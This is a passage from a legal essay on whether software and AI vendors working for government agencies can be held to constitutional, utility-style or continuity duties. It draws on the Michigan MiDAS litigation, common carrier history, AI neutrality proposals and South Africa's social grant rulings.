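The more serious criticism is that governments can escape their duties by outsourcing. Yates, in *End-Running the First Amendment in Public Schools* (Oklahoma Bar Journal, 2025), identifies a contradiction in the public function test, because the fact that a private company performs a function suggests that the function is not exclusively public. Notice & Comment's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* proposes asking instead which functions should carry constitutional duties no matter who performs them,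 with prisons as an example. This test would fit benefits decisions well, but judges would have to decide what counts as a proper function of government, and they would disagree about schools.

A state can't always escape its constitutional duties by outsourcing, as *West* shows. An agency that hires a contractor also remains bound itself, as Indiana did after it hired IBM. A state is more likely to escape those duties when it stops making the decision and pays a private body to make it instead.

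### How contractors, funded providers and independent companies fare

Government contractors are the most exposed of the three to constitutional claims. A state need not offer benefits, but it owes due process when it takes them away. A claimant can therefore argue that a vendor whose system writes the notices or makes the final decision has taken on a constitutional duty, much as the prison doctor did. The argument is weaker against a firm that only supplies a calculator or maintains a database.

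Whether the Constitution binds a publicly funded provider depends heavily on the service and the place. Charter schools have a real chance of being state actors, but Medicare Advantage insurers probably are not. In *American Manufacturers v. Sullivan* (1999), the Supreme Court held that private insurers were not state actors when they withheld payment for an injured worker's treatment pending a review of whether it was necessary, even though Pennsylvania law authorised them to do so. A year earlier, in *Grijalva v. Shalala*, a federal appeals court had ruled that private Medicare plans acted for the government when they refused care. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the appeals court to reconsider in light of *Sullivan* and new Medicare legislation. Section 1983 would be little help to these patients anyway, because it covers people who act under state law and Medicare is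 a federal programme.

Independent providers fail almost every test. The Constitution would bind them mainly if the government dictated a chatbot's answers or if a company worked with officials to seize someone's property. If OpenAI closed a woman's account halfway through her benefits appeal, she would have no more constitutional protection than Catherine Jackson had and, unlike Jackson, could not complain to a utility regulator.

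## Have courts treated software vendors as arms of the state?

In 2018 one federal judge, David Lawson, did so at least provisionally, ruling that claimants caught up in MiDAS, Michigan's automated fraud system, had alleged enough to sue two contractors for violating the Constitution. The case lasted more than five years and ended in a small settlement before reaching a jury. It is still the fullest test of whether a company that builds decision software for an agency itself owes people due process.

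### The proposal and a reply to it

Crawford and Schultz argued in *AI Systems as State Actors* that courts should treat vendors that supply software to government agencies as state actors. They object that people who sue over faulty software usually sue the agency, which may be unable to explain or repair it. In Houston, the teachers' union sued the school district for rating teachers with a secret formula owned by SAS Institute, a software company. SAS let one expert examine the system, but only at its office, on a company laptop, with pen and paper. A judge held that the due process claim could go to trial because teachers could not check their own scores. The district then settled and dropped the software, but SAS never had to defend its formula. Vendors also sell the same systems in different states, so a ruling against one agency does not stop another from buying software with the same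 faults.

They argue that a vendor that supplies the logic of a decision is itself a source of the constitutional harm. They rely partly on *West*, the prison doctor's case.

"AI Systems as State Actors" goes too far when it describes the state in the Arkansas and Idaho home-care cases as "merely a shell to house unconstitutional activity". Idaho had built its faulty formula from its own records. Later evidence showed that Michigan's agency wrote the rules that MiDAS applied.

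One reply is that agencies already answer for whatever they adopt. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, would hold AI that the state uses to "the same standards that apply to any instrument of public rule". Their main concern is who may authorise these systems, but the principle suggests that the vendor's status matters little. An agency that cannot explain its software has failed its own duty, and a court can order it to stop. Florida's Medicaid case supports this reply, since the families won a ruling against state officials without needing to sue Deloitte, and the state rewrote its notices within months.

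The reply is weaker when people want compensation. States are generally immune from damages claims in federal court, and their officials have partial immunity. Someone who lost a tax refund because of a mistaken fraud finding may therefore be able to sue only the contractor.

### What the judge decided in 2018

The MiDAS claimants sued three companies: FAST, which built the system; CSG, which managed the project; and SAS, which supplied a companion program for detecting fraud. They also sued agency officials and twelve company employees.

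The companies first argued that the case could not continue without the state of Michigan. If Lawson had agreed, the suit would probably have ended, because the state was immune. He rejected the argument because the claimants wanted only damages for past harm, which the companies could pay without the state's involvement.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, SAS and CSG also argued to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that they were not state actors, a point FAST did not raise at this stage. Judge Lawson accepted that a government contract is not enough, as *Rendell-Baker* had held, but he relied on the details of these contracts. CSG ran the office that controlled the project and was responsible for "utilizing and mentoring" the state employees on a joint team. SAS had to test its software, fix defects and tune its performance under the direction of state project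 managers. Lawson thought these terms suggested that the companies were "entwined" with the agency. A judge assumes at this stage that the claimants' allegations are true, so he was only allowing them to try to prove state action.

His reasoning is hard to follow. He wrote that the public function test "plays no role here", but on the next page he wrote that administering unemployment benefits is, without question, a power "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State", which is almost the definition of that test. He may have meant only that, as in *West*, the company's power over claimants came from state law. The historical claim is also doubtful, because some American trade unions paid out-of-work benefits before any state did. A year later, *Halleck* made the test harder to meet. The claimants would have had a stronger argument if they had relied on a narrower function, such as deciding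 that someone has defrauded a state programme and seizing her tax refund.

The argument from the contracts, by contrast, covers too much. Large software contracts commonly require the supplier to test the product, fix it and work with the agency's staff. If those duties made a supplier a state actor, the supplier of an agency's email system might be one too. Crawford and Schultz's distinction between a tool and the logic of a decision would avoid this result, but Lawson did not use it.

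He dismissed the federal claims against the twelve company employees, because the complaint did not specify what any of them had personally done.

### Who wrote the rules, the code and the letters

By December 2020 SAS was no longer a defendant, and the original complaint's claims for negligence, breach of warranty and failure to warn were gone. Only the due process claim remained, so the claimants could win damages in this suit only under the Constitution.

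FAST and CSG replied that the agency alone had decided how to treat claimants. The evidence was more mixed:

| Part of MiDAS | The agency | FAST | CSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for finding fraud | Wrote and controlled them | Turned them into code | Advised staff to stress that silence could count as fraud |
| Automatic decisions | Chose to use them | Built them | Helped write the tender that required them |
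| Averaged wages | Adopted the policy | Built it into the system | Recommended it |
| Questionnaires and notices | Approved the wording | Developed the templates; its role in the wording is disputed | Suggested clearer wording, which the agency ignored |

CSG could cite its advice in favour of human review, but an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, which would have encouraged staff to agree with the software. CSG also helped to write the tender, which specified software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". It suggested removing some questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as the option to say that an overpayment was a mistake.

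FAST had a better case on the rules than on the letters. Clayton Tierney, who led the project for the agency, testified that the agency had exclusive control of the rules. But he also said that FAST employees had helped draft the forms, and the head of the drafting team said FAST employees had been members of the team. Another agency manager testified that no FAST employee had helped with the wording. FAST's contract required it to develop the templates and make sure they met federal and state delivery requirements.

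A vendor in this position has two defences that tend to undermine each other. If it only did what the agency ordered, it can deny that it caused the harm, but state direction can make a private party a state actor. If it used its own professional judgement, like the nursing homes in *Blum*, it looks less like a state actor but is more clearly responsible for the result. The claimants argued that the companies and the agency had worked together throughout, which supports both state action and causation.

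### Did the companies cause the harm?

The companies next argued that the claimants lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case. The claimants had to show that their injuries were "fairly traceable" to the companies, which is easier than proving legal responsibility. Lawson found that they had done so in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (December 2020). He had little sympathy for FAST's argument that it had followed the agency's instructions, and compared it to the defence of "just following orders". He thought the question was closer for CSG. Advice alone might not have been enough, but CSG had also helped to manage the project from day to day.

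In March 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan applied the stricter test, which required the claimants to produce evidence that the harm would not have occurred without the companies and was a foreseeable result of their work. Judge Lawson compared CSG to a probation officer who recommends a treatment programme to a sentencing judge. The sentencing judge makes the final decision, but it is natural for the judge to follow an expert adviser's recommendation. Lawson called FAST's arguments "more compelling" because FAST may have had little control over policy, but he left the question for a jury.

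The companies also argued again that they were not state actors. Lawson rejected this briefly, citing his December ruling, which mainly concerned injury and causation. The case therefore did little to develop the law on when a software company becomes a state actor, even though both sides had gathered years of evidence.

Three of the claimants had gone bankrupt without listing this lawsuit among their assets, and the companies also argued that these claims now belonged to the claimants' bankruptcy estates. Lawson allowed the three to continue for the time being, but other people bankrupted by a wrongful debt could lose the right to sue over it for the same reason.

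### Officials have an immunity that companies lack

Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they broke law that was clearly established at the time. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, denied it to the agency's officials. The court observed that "MiDAS did not create itself" and rejected their attempt to blame the computer.

Four years later the same court granted immunity to the two officials still in the case, the agency's former director and Stephen Geskey, the lawyer who had advised against the fraud rules. The opinion, published on FindLaw as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, relied on facts that had emerged since 2019. Lawson had refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected and had dismissed one of the five, so the court considered only four claimants. The agency had not cut off current payments to any of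 them. It had accused each of fraud in an earlier period, and they had at least 30 days and several levels of appeal before it took any money. *Goldberg* concerns people whose current payments stop, and the majority found no precedent clearly establishing that Michigan's forms were unconstitutional in this different situation. It did not decide whether they were.

The majority would have ruled the same way if agency staff had done all the work by hand, and wrote that "Technology has nothing to do with it". It also agreed that it makes no sense to let a computer program judge whether someone meant to deceive. The dissenting judge argued that people were injured when the agency declared them guilty of fraud, and that they were entitled to proper notice and a hearing first. The majority's account fits the procedure on paper, but the dissent is closer to Michelle Davison's account of losing her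 tax refund without warning.

As the majority said, a claimant whose current benefits had stopped without warning would have had a much stronger case. The refusal of a class action therefore mattered greatly. MiDAS applied the same rules to everyone, but people differed in what notice they received and what they lost.

The companies could not claim this immunity. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court denied it to guards at a privately run prison, partly because competition and insurance already discourage private firms from being too timid. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court granted it to a private lawyer whom a city had hired for a single investigation. A large software company is more like the prison firm than the lawyer.

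A contractor can still argue that it relied in good faith on the law as it stood. FAST made this argument, saying that nothing had prohibited automatic decisions when it built MiDAS. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan disagreed in the 2021 ruling. Michigan law already required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims, and a computer program is not a representative. The requirement of specific notice was also decades old.

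Federal appeals courts generally hold a company liable under Section 1983 only for its own policies or customs, so a prison contractor is not liable merely because one guard was brutal. The rule protects a software company less, because its code applies the same design choice to everyone.

Rather oddly, the officials who controlled MiDAS were immune, while the companies that had advised them and carried out their instructions still faced a trial.

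| Defendant | Damages for past losses | An order to change the system |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | Generally not in federal court; sometimes in state court | Yes, usually through a suit against its officials |
| Officials personally | Only if they broke clearly established law | Not in their personal capacity |
| Contractor that is a state actor | Yes, if it caused the violation and has no good-faith defence | Possible, but the agency usually decides whether to keep using the system |

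### A small settlement

The trial never took place. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reported in January 2024 that the claimants had dropped the case. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, the four shared $180,000, an average of $45,000 each before any legal fees. Lawyers for both companies said that their clients would clearly have won at trial, and FAST's side added that the claimants had conceded that it was not responsible for any of the harm. The companies had an obvious interest in describing the outcome that way, but $180,000 is not much after almost seven years of litigation, so the claimants' lawyers probably did not expect a large verdict.

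In the same month, on 29 January, a Michigan court gave final approval to the separate $20 million settlement with the state, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people were entitled to a share, so the average share was less than $7,000. They could sue the state for damages because the Michigan Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that the state constitution allowed such claims.

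The state thus paid more than a hundred times as much as its contractors. This is some evidence that agencies can be held responsible for what they adopt, but that depends on state law, and claimants elsewhere may have no similar right to damages.

### Which federal rights can people still enforce?

A claimant who proves that a vendor is a state actor must still identify a federal right that the vendor violated. Section 1983 covers rights under federal statutes as well as the Constitution, and people who sue over benefits have often relied on both. The Tennessee enrollees, for example, won on both Medicaid law and due process.

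The U.S. Supreme Court made the statutory claims harder to bring in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025). South Carolina had excluded Planned Parenthood from its Medicaid programme. A patient sued under a provision of the Medicaid statute that lets people choose any qualified provider, and the Court held 6–3 that she could not enforce it. When a state breaks a condition attached to federal money, the usual penalty is losing the money. Individuals can sue only if Congress clearly and unambiguously gave them a personal right. In May 2026 a court applied *Medina* beyond Medicaid, to food aid in Alaska.

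The decision could matter in a future case like MiDAS. To receive funding under federal law, states must give people who are denied unemployment benefits a fair hearing. It is now less certain that a claimant could sue a state, or a contractor acting for it, under that provision.

Constitutional claims survive *Medina* because they do not depend on whether Congress meant to let people sue. The appeals court upheld the Florida Medicaid ruling on due process grounds more than a year after that decision. But due process covers less than the benefits statutes do. Suppose a vendor's software takes three months to process a food-aid application that federal law requires the state to decide within 30 days. The delay would clearly violate the statute, but the applicant might be unable to sue over it. A due process claim would also be uncertain, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether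 applicants for a benefit have the same protection as current recipients.

Claimants avoid most of these difficulties when a statute applies directly to private companies. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let older job applicants pursue age-discrimination claims together against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The applicants did not have to show that Workday was acting for the state.

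## Do the duties of common carriers and utilities fit AI providers?

Catherine Jackson lost her constitutional case against Metropolitan Edison, but Pennsylvania's utility regulator now gives electricity customers much of what she asked for. Private businesses have owed duties to the public for centuries without becoming part of the state. Some of these duties would suit AI companies well, but they mostly concern whether a customer gets service and at what price, and have less to do with whether an answer is correct.

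### From innkeepers to utilities

English judges held that certain trades could not choose their customers. An innkeeper with a free room had to take in any traveller who could pay. A common carrier, which offered to transport goods or people for anyone, had to accept them on reasonable terms. In 1701 Chief Justice Holt said that if a horse lost a shoe on the road, the rider could sue a blacksmith who refused to replace it, because the smith had publicly offered his trade.

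American legislatures later went further and controlled prices. In 1871 Illinois capped what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge. Much of the Midwest's grain passed through fourteen warehouses, run by nine firms that set their prices together. Ira Munn and George Scott charged more than the cap and had no licence, and a court fined them $100. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Waite wrote that an owner who devotes property to a public use "must submit to be controlled by the public for the common good". Justice Field dissented, arguing that this would let a legislature fix the price of almost anything. He was roughly right, since the Court held in 1934, in a case about milk, that there is no closed list of businesses whose prices a state may regulate.

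Congress passed its first general railroad statute in 1887. It extended the statute to telegraph and telephone companies in 1910, and in 1934 gave those companies their own regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). From 1907, states set up commissions to supervise gas, electricity and other public utilities. The details varied, but the main duties were:

- To serve everyone in the area who applied and could pay.
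- To charge reasonable rates, which the company had to publish and the commission could change.
- To avoid unjust discrimination between customers. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, notes that this left room for wholesale prices and discounts for distance.
- To give notice before disconnecting a customer.
- To keep the service running. A telephone company, for example, generally needed the FCC's permission to withdraw from a route.

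These duties could cover private conduct that the Constitution did not. In 1937 a railway forced Arthur Mitchell, a Black congressman with a first-class ticket, into an inferior segregated carriage. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that the railway had broken the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. But the ruling required only equal carriages, and segregation on trains continued. The case shows that the effect of a ban on "unjust" discrimination depends heavily on who interprets it.

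### How a disconnection rule works

If a Pennsylvania household falls behind on its electricity bill today, the company must follow these steps:

1. It sends a written notice at least 10 days before the cut-off, with the reason, the amount due and an explanation of how to object.
2. It tries to reach an adult in the household at least three days beforehand.
3. If the customer disputes the bill in time, the company must investigate and report back, usually within 30 days. It can't disconnect her over the disputed amount in the meantime, though she must pay the rest.
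4. If she is still dissatisfied, she can complain to the commission. Its staff look into the complaint informally, and she can then ask for a formal hearing before an administrative law judge.

A doctor's certificate can postpone a utility cut-off, and poorer households have extra protection in winter. In 1978 Congress asked every state to consider a similar rule for electricity that would require notice and a chance to dispute the reasons.

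This is close to what the Supreme Court required of Memphis's city utility the same year, and in some respects more generous. It covers most of the protections listed in *Goldberg*, including an independent decision-maker, and customers rarely need a lawyer. The companies can recover the cost through the rates the commission approves, but an AI company would have to absorb it or raise its prices.

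As an exception to the rule, a company can disconnect a customer immediately for tampering with the meter or using the service fraudulently, and explain afterwards. Metropolitan Edison believed that someone had tampered with Jackson's meter, so she might have lost her electricity just as quickly under today's rule. AI companies close accounts for suspected misuse as well as unpaid bills, so a similar exception could remove much of the protection unless the law defined misuse narrowly.

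### Which businesses should owe these duties?

A legislature that wants to extend these duties to AI needs a reason to choose some businesses and not others. Judges and scholars have relied on four main reasons.

The oldest test is whether the business holds itself out as serving the public, as Holt's blacksmith did. ChatGPT and many tutoring apps would qualify because they are open to almost anyone who accepts their terms. A benefits adviser open to every claimant in a state would also qualify, but one that a charity offers only to its own clients would not. Reid points out that a company can escape the duty by breaking it, because a company that turns people away no longer serves everyone and so is not a common carrier. Alpha's private campuses select their pupils, so on this test they would owe less than a school that took all applicants.

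Monopoly is a better reason to impose these duties. Someone whose only electricity company refuses to serve her cannot buy power elsewhere, but a person who dislikes one general chatbot can open another within minutes. An AI benefits adviser would have a monopoly only if the agency made it the sole way to apply, and the company would then probably be a government contractor. Parents can usually move a child from an AI-run school to a district school, though a mid-year move is disruptive. However, monopoly has never defined which businesses are common carriers. Lawmakers have applied that status to many transport firms with competitors, but not to dominant makers of sweets and spectacles.

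A test based on necessity would cover too many businesses, as the Supreme Court's comparison with grocers in *Jackson* suggests. In principle nobody needs a chatbot to claim a benefit, but some people who could not get through to Florida's Medicaid phone line may have had no other source of advice. Children must go to school, but the law doesn't require them to learn from a particular company's software.

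The last reason is that the public has given the business something in return. Utilities often received exclusive territories and the right to run lines along public streets. Unbound Academy has a charter and public money, so this reason fits it well. The reason would also fit the provider of a benefits adviser if an agency gave that provider access to claimants' records. Providers of general chatbots have received nothing so specific.

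No single reason for imposing duties applies to all three services. The case for them is strongest when a public body has brought people to the service by funding it, giving it special access, or making it hard to avoid.

### Reid's objection

Reid, a law professor, thinks asking whether a company is a common carrier distracts people from harder questions. He separates three: which companies the law covers, what it requires of them, and what the First Amendment allows. American history contains many answers to each. In 1848, New York required telegraph companies to send messages in the order they arrived, but let them make special arrangements for newspapers. Congress later required cable companies to reserve channels for local broadcasters. For decades, the FCC made broadcasters present different sides of public controversies.

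These rules can make no sense when applied to a different technology. Reid asks whether a search engine, whose purpose is to rank pages by relevance, would have to deliver its results in some rote order, like telegrams. The problem is worse for chatbots. A telephone company carries the caller's words, but a chatbot writes its own reply, so it is unclear what a duty to carry would mean.

This is a good reason not to expect a court to settle much by calling OpenAI a common carrier. It is a weaker objection to a statute that names the companies and spells out their duties, which is how Congress has usually regulated carriers since 1887. Refusing someone an account because of her race and closing her account without warning are also fairly easy to define. Reid's argument applies mainly to rules about what a service must say or display.

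### Proposals for AI

The best-developed proposals treat AI as a problem of market power. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate the lower layers, and several also compete with the businesses they supply.

The strongest tool Narechania and Sitaraman propose is structural separation, which bars a company from operating in two layers at once. A 1906 statute did something similar when it stopped railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Alternatively, a regulator could let companies stay in both layers but require them to treat all customers equally and publish their prices. Narechania and Sitaraman regard this as second best because the regulator would have to detect subtle favouritism, whereas it can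 easily see whether a company owns a prohibited business. They also suggest interoperability rules, like those that let people keep their phone number when they change provider.

In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) focus on models and draft a statute. Adapting language from the 1934 communications statute, they would prohibit "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similar customers in price, access, speed or reliability. They would also bar model companies from charging customers for switching or using customers' confidential business information to compete with them.

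Their case study is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2025, press reports said OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Within a month, Anthropic told Windsurf its direct access to Claude models would end within five days. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code. Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors, and the sale to OpenAI was never completed.

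Ramzanali and Rajan's rule might not have stopped Anthropic, although they believe it would have. Anthropic could argue that a customer about to join its main rival was not in a similar position to its other customers. But that customer, a company worth billions, had less warning than a Pennsylvania household that owes money for electricity.

Both proposals mainly protect businesses that build on AI models. Neutrality could help individuals indirectly. For example, if a legal-aid charity built a benefits adviser on Claude, Anthropic could not cut the charity off to promote its own product. The draft statute also bans unreasonable preferences for any "person or class of persons", which a court might apply to an ordinary subscriber. The statute requires companies to publish their policies on denying service, but not to warn a particular user, give her reasons or hear her objection.

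Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, come closer to the individual's problem. They argue that people excluded from foundation models could suffer serious economic disadvantage, and they compare access to the models with access to electricity. But they too propose only a rule against discrimination, which a company could satisfy by giving every user the same bad notice.

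### Competition

One objection is that customers can leave. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that 40% of business spending on access to models went to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI and 21% to Google. OpenAI's share had been about half at the end of 2023, so a company can lose its lead quickly. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has great power for a few months after a major release. That may be long enough to ruin a start-up.

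It is less of a threat to someone with a question about her benefits, who rarely needs the best model. She would mainly lose her saved conversations, uploaded letters and half-finished appeal. A duty to let users download these files, and to give them time to do so, would solve most of that problem without price controls.

Freely available models might also limit the leading companies' power, but Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that these models are enough, because developers would still depend on a few companies for chips and cloud computing. Competition also does little to correct mistakes that customers can't see. For example, the woman who was told she had six months to appeal had no reason to switch until the deadline had passed.

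### The end of federal net neutrality

Net neutrality rules stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful websites and services. The FCC adopted versions in 2010 and 2015, repealed the second in 2017, and adopted another in 2024. A federal appeals court struck down the 2024 version on 2 January 2025.

The ruling depended on how the court classified broadband. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that federal law treats "telecommunications services" as common carriers but regulates "information services" lightly. The court held that broadband is an information service because it gives users the capability to obtain and use information. Courts had previously accepted either classification from the FCC, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret such statutes for themselves.

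The definition of an information service includes a capability for "generating" information, which describes a chatbot even better than a broadband connection. The FCC therefore almost certainly could not make AI companies common carriers under the existing statute, but Congress could do so with a new one. States may also have room to act, since California, New York and Washington kept their own net neutrality rules. The ruling limits what can be done under an old statute and does not address whether neutrality is good policy. But the repeated reversals show the risk of leaving these duties to an agency whose leadership changes with the president.

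### Free speech

The First Amendment is the most serious legal obstacle. In 2021, Florida and Texas restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote posts, and compared the companies to common carriers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts for a feed, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a better balance of views.

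Both states also required companies to tell users why they had removed a post, and Texas required an appeal process. These requirements are much closer to due process than anything in the AI neutrality proposal. One appeals court had blocked Florida's explanation rule as too burdensome for companies that remove millions of posts, while another had upheld the Texas version. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider whether such requirements unduly burden the companies' speech. An AI company would have a weaker objection if it had to explain only why it closed accounts, and not why its chatbot declined each question, because the burden would be lighter.

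Later rulings have gone both ways. DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time‑Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026) describes a February decision that relied on *Moody* to stop Virginia from limiting children's daily use of social media. In August, a federal judge in California refused to block that state's restrictions on personalised feeds for children (Davila, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the resulting distinction, which treats a platform's decision to block something as speech but not its decision to recommend something.

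Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a suit in which the same issue was still in dispute in late 2026.

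The digital-rights group EFF warns that if chatbots had no free-speech protection, the government could ban those that criticise it. That is a strong reason to give them some protection, but not to treat everything an AI company does as speech. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that some of the choices developers make are expressive and many are not. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, the trade group behind the *Moody* litigation, put most weight on the rights of listeners. But those constitutional rights restrain the government, and would not oblige OpenAI to keep a listener's account open.

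A lawsuit in Colorado could test how far these arguments limit non-discrimination duties. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a state law against discrimination by automated systems, partly on free-speech grounds. The federal government joined the suit on xAI's side (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). According to HR Dive, the court suspended enforcement because both sides asked it to, so the suspension was not a ruling on the law itself.

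The Cato Institute (2026) supports xAI's position with *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay-rights group despite a state anti-discrimination law. The organisers objected to the group's message, but not to gay people marching with other groups. *Hurley* therefore helps an AI company that resists a duty to express particular views much more than one that refuses accounts to a class of people.

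### Which duties transfer

| Duty of carriers and utilities | What it would mean for an AI provider | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Serve all comers | Open accounts to anyone eligible, whatever their race, religion or disability | Well |
| Treat similar customers alike | Offer the same model, speed and reliability at the same price | Well for access, badly for the content of answers |
| Warn before disconnection | Give notice, a reason, time to object and a chance to download files | Well, with a narrow exception for dangerous misuse |
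| Keep the service running | Give users time to finish a claim or a school year before closing the service | Fairly well |
| Charge reasonable rates | Let a regulator control prices | Badly for free chatbots, better where a school or agency cannot easily switch |
| Carry every lawful message | Answer every lawful question | Badly |

The warning before disconnection is the most useful of these for individuals. It would give an OpenAI user in the middle of a benefits appeal a version of the protection that Jackson wanted, without making the company a state actor. A legislature could limit the requirement to paid accounts and to services that help people with official claims, so that companies would not have to hold hearings for spammers.

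The duty to explain carries over to AI providers only in part. A utility must explain a bill or a disconnection, both of which it decides itself. With a benefits chatbot, the reasons the claimant most needs have to come from the agency, which decides the claim. An AI tutor that holds a child back makes its own decision, but carrier law offers little guidance on how to explain such a judgement.

Carrier law is also a poor guide to liability for wrong answers. In 1887 Frank Primrose, a Philadelphia wool dealer, sent his agent a coded telegram. Western Union changed "bay" to "buy", so the agent bought a large amount of unwanted wool and Primrose lost about $20,000. The terms on the back of the telegram form limited the company's liability for errors unless the sender paid extra to have the message repeated. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1894, so Primrose could recover only the $1.15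 he had paid for the telegram. OpenAI's $100 limit on liability works in much the same way.

The rules for electricity meters are more promising. Commissions limit how inaccurate a meter may be, often to about 2%, and require companies to test their meters. A regulator could test an AI benefits adviser on questions with definite answers, such as how long someone has to appeal, and publish the error rate. This would raise fewer free-speech problems than a general duty to be accurate, because the government would not have to judge matters of opinion.

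## How do South Africa, Britain and Germany bind private providers?

The duties of carriers and utilities come mostly from statutes for particular trades. In South Africa, Britain and Germany, people can also rely on constitutional or human rights against some private companies. When such rights apply between private parties, lawyers call it horizontal effect, though only Germany's approach fits the term well. South African courts look mainly at the work a company does. British courts do too, but they have read their test so narrowly that Parliament has intervened three times. German courts ask how much power a company has to shut people out of social life.

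### The company that paid South Africa's grants

In 2012 the South African Social Security Agency hired Cash Paymaster Services, a private company, for five years to pay the country's social grants, which support poor children, pensioners and disabled people, among others. AllPay, a losing bidder, sued. In 2013 the Constitutional Court held that the agency had awarded the contract unlawfully, partly because its unclear instructions about biometric checks had left only one bidder in the second round.

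The Court then had to decide what to do about the contract, since cancelling it at once could have stopped payments to millions of people. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Allpay Consolidated Investment Holdings (Pty) Ltd and Others v Chief Executive Officer* (2014) held that Cash Paymaster had to keep a workable payment system going until another was ready. It rejected the argument, made by the agency and the company, that if the contract was invalid, Cash Paymaster would have no obligations and could leave. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to social security, and it binds every "organ of state", including any institution that performs a public function under legislation. Cash Paymaster was an organ of state for this contract, even if the government did not control it, because it ran grant payments nationwide under a social security statute and acted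 as the "gatekeeper" of the right. The tender documents had also made the work subject to the constitution, and the longer the company paid the grants, the more people depended on it.

Under the ruling, the agency also remained responsible for the grants, and the company's other business stayed private. But Cash Paymaster had to file an audited statement of its expenses, income and net profit under the contract, and the agency had to get it independently checked. The Court reasoned that the contract's invalidity should not cause the company a loss, but that the company had no right to profit from the contract either.

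The agency ran a new tender, chose nobody, and told the Court in November 2015 that it would pay the grants itself from April 2017. By April 2016 the official in charge of the project knew this was impossible. The agency did not tell the Court until 28 February 2017, a month before the contract ended. The Black Sash Trust, a human-rights organisation, brought an urgent case, and the judges ruled two days after the hearing. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2017) required Cash Paymaster to:

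- Keep paying grants for another 12 months on the terms of the old contract. If it wanted a different price, it could ask the National Treasury to investigate and make a recommendation to the Court.
- Keep recipients' data private, and not invite them to share it for marketing.
- File audited accounts for the contract within 30 days of its end, and give the agency's auditors "unfettered access" to its financial information.

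The company had argued that only a negotiated contract could settle what it owed. The Court disagreed, but it accepted that the duty lasted only while nobody else could pay the grants. The post office said it could do so soon, but the Court could not check this. The Court also admitted that its order "pushes at" the limits of its own powers. A year later, in *South African Social Security Agency and Others v Minister of Social Development* (2018), the Constitutional Court of South Africa extended the company's duty by six months for people who received their grants in cash, so for them it lasted a year and a half beyond the original contract.

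### Continuity as a duty for AI providers

The *Goldberg* list has no equivalent of this duty. A hearing protects one person against a wrong decision, but it doesn't help her if the whole payment system stops.

Suppose a state's Medicaid agency relies on a company's AI model to process applications, and the company raises its price or withdraws the model. Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' warning, but an agency would need far longer to find a replacement. The South African agency's first tender took nearly three years, and the agency estimated that a new system would need at least two. Even a routine upgrade could produce different decisions on the same applications, so the agency would have to test the newer model first. A continuity duty could require the company to keep the old version available in the meantime.

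An agency can and should write much of this into its contract. But the duty matters most when the contract has ended or turned out to be invalid, and in those cases the South African rulings go further than ordinary procurement law.

The duty should attach to the service, not the software. Nobody would have benefited from a rule that kept Michigan's MiDAS running. The duty can also entrench the existing provider. The South African court recognised that rivals would probably not bid for a short contract because the start-up costs were too high, so it required the new tender to offer a five-year contract. Cash Paymaster kept the work anyway. A rule for AI vendors would therefore need to require them to hand over records in a form that a competitor can use. Vendors would presumably charge more for accepting such a rule.

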